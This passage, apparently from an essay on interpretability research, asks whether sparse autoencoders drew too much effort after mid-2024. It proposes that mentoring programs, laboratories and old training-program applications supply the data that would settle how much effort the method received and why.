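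The argument that sparse autoencoders drew too much effort is most convincing for the work on new designs from about mid-2024. By then, Casper had publicly asked for comparisons with other methods, Makelov, Lange and colleagues had shown one way to make them, and Gemma Scope was about to make them much easier. Testing whether better reconstruction of activations helped with anything would have been more useful than another design that reconstructed them slightly better. Kantamneni and colleagues published a thorough test in February 2025, about half a year after Gemma Scope, and found no significant improvement across eight designs. That delay is short by the standards of science, and the field changed direction soon afterward. The earlier work looks like a reasonable bet, since few people were involved and nobody knew whether the method would scale.

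### Data that would settle the matter

Nobody has measured how much time researchers spent on sparse autoencoders. Mentoring programs could provide part of the answer by using their records to count projects on each method in each quarter since 2022. Laboratories could do the same with staff time and computing power. Paper counts are easier to get, but they lag behind the work and leave out projects that failed.

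To find out what caused the turn, someone could ask researchers when they began working on sparse autoencoders and what they had read or seen by then. Old applications to training programs would be better evidence, because memories are unreliable after several years and applicants often explain why they want to work on a problem. If most applicants from early 2023 cited superposition, and most from 2024 cited Anthropic's results or a mentor, that would support the view that explanations of superposition started the turn and other causes enlarged it.

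Judging whether the effort was excessive also requires knowing what people expected at the time. Casper's ten predictions are a rare written record of those expectations. If more researchers had put probabilities on what sparse autoencoders would achieve, we could compare them with the share of effort the method received.

Researchers can still collect such records for the next case. Cammarata's essay offers a vivid new account of what neural networks are like, and Greenspan and colleagues have announced that they will try to repeat the progression from toy model to tool. Researchers could write down now how much they expect from each approach and how much time they plan to give it, then check in two years whether they had based their effort on the evidence or on the essay.
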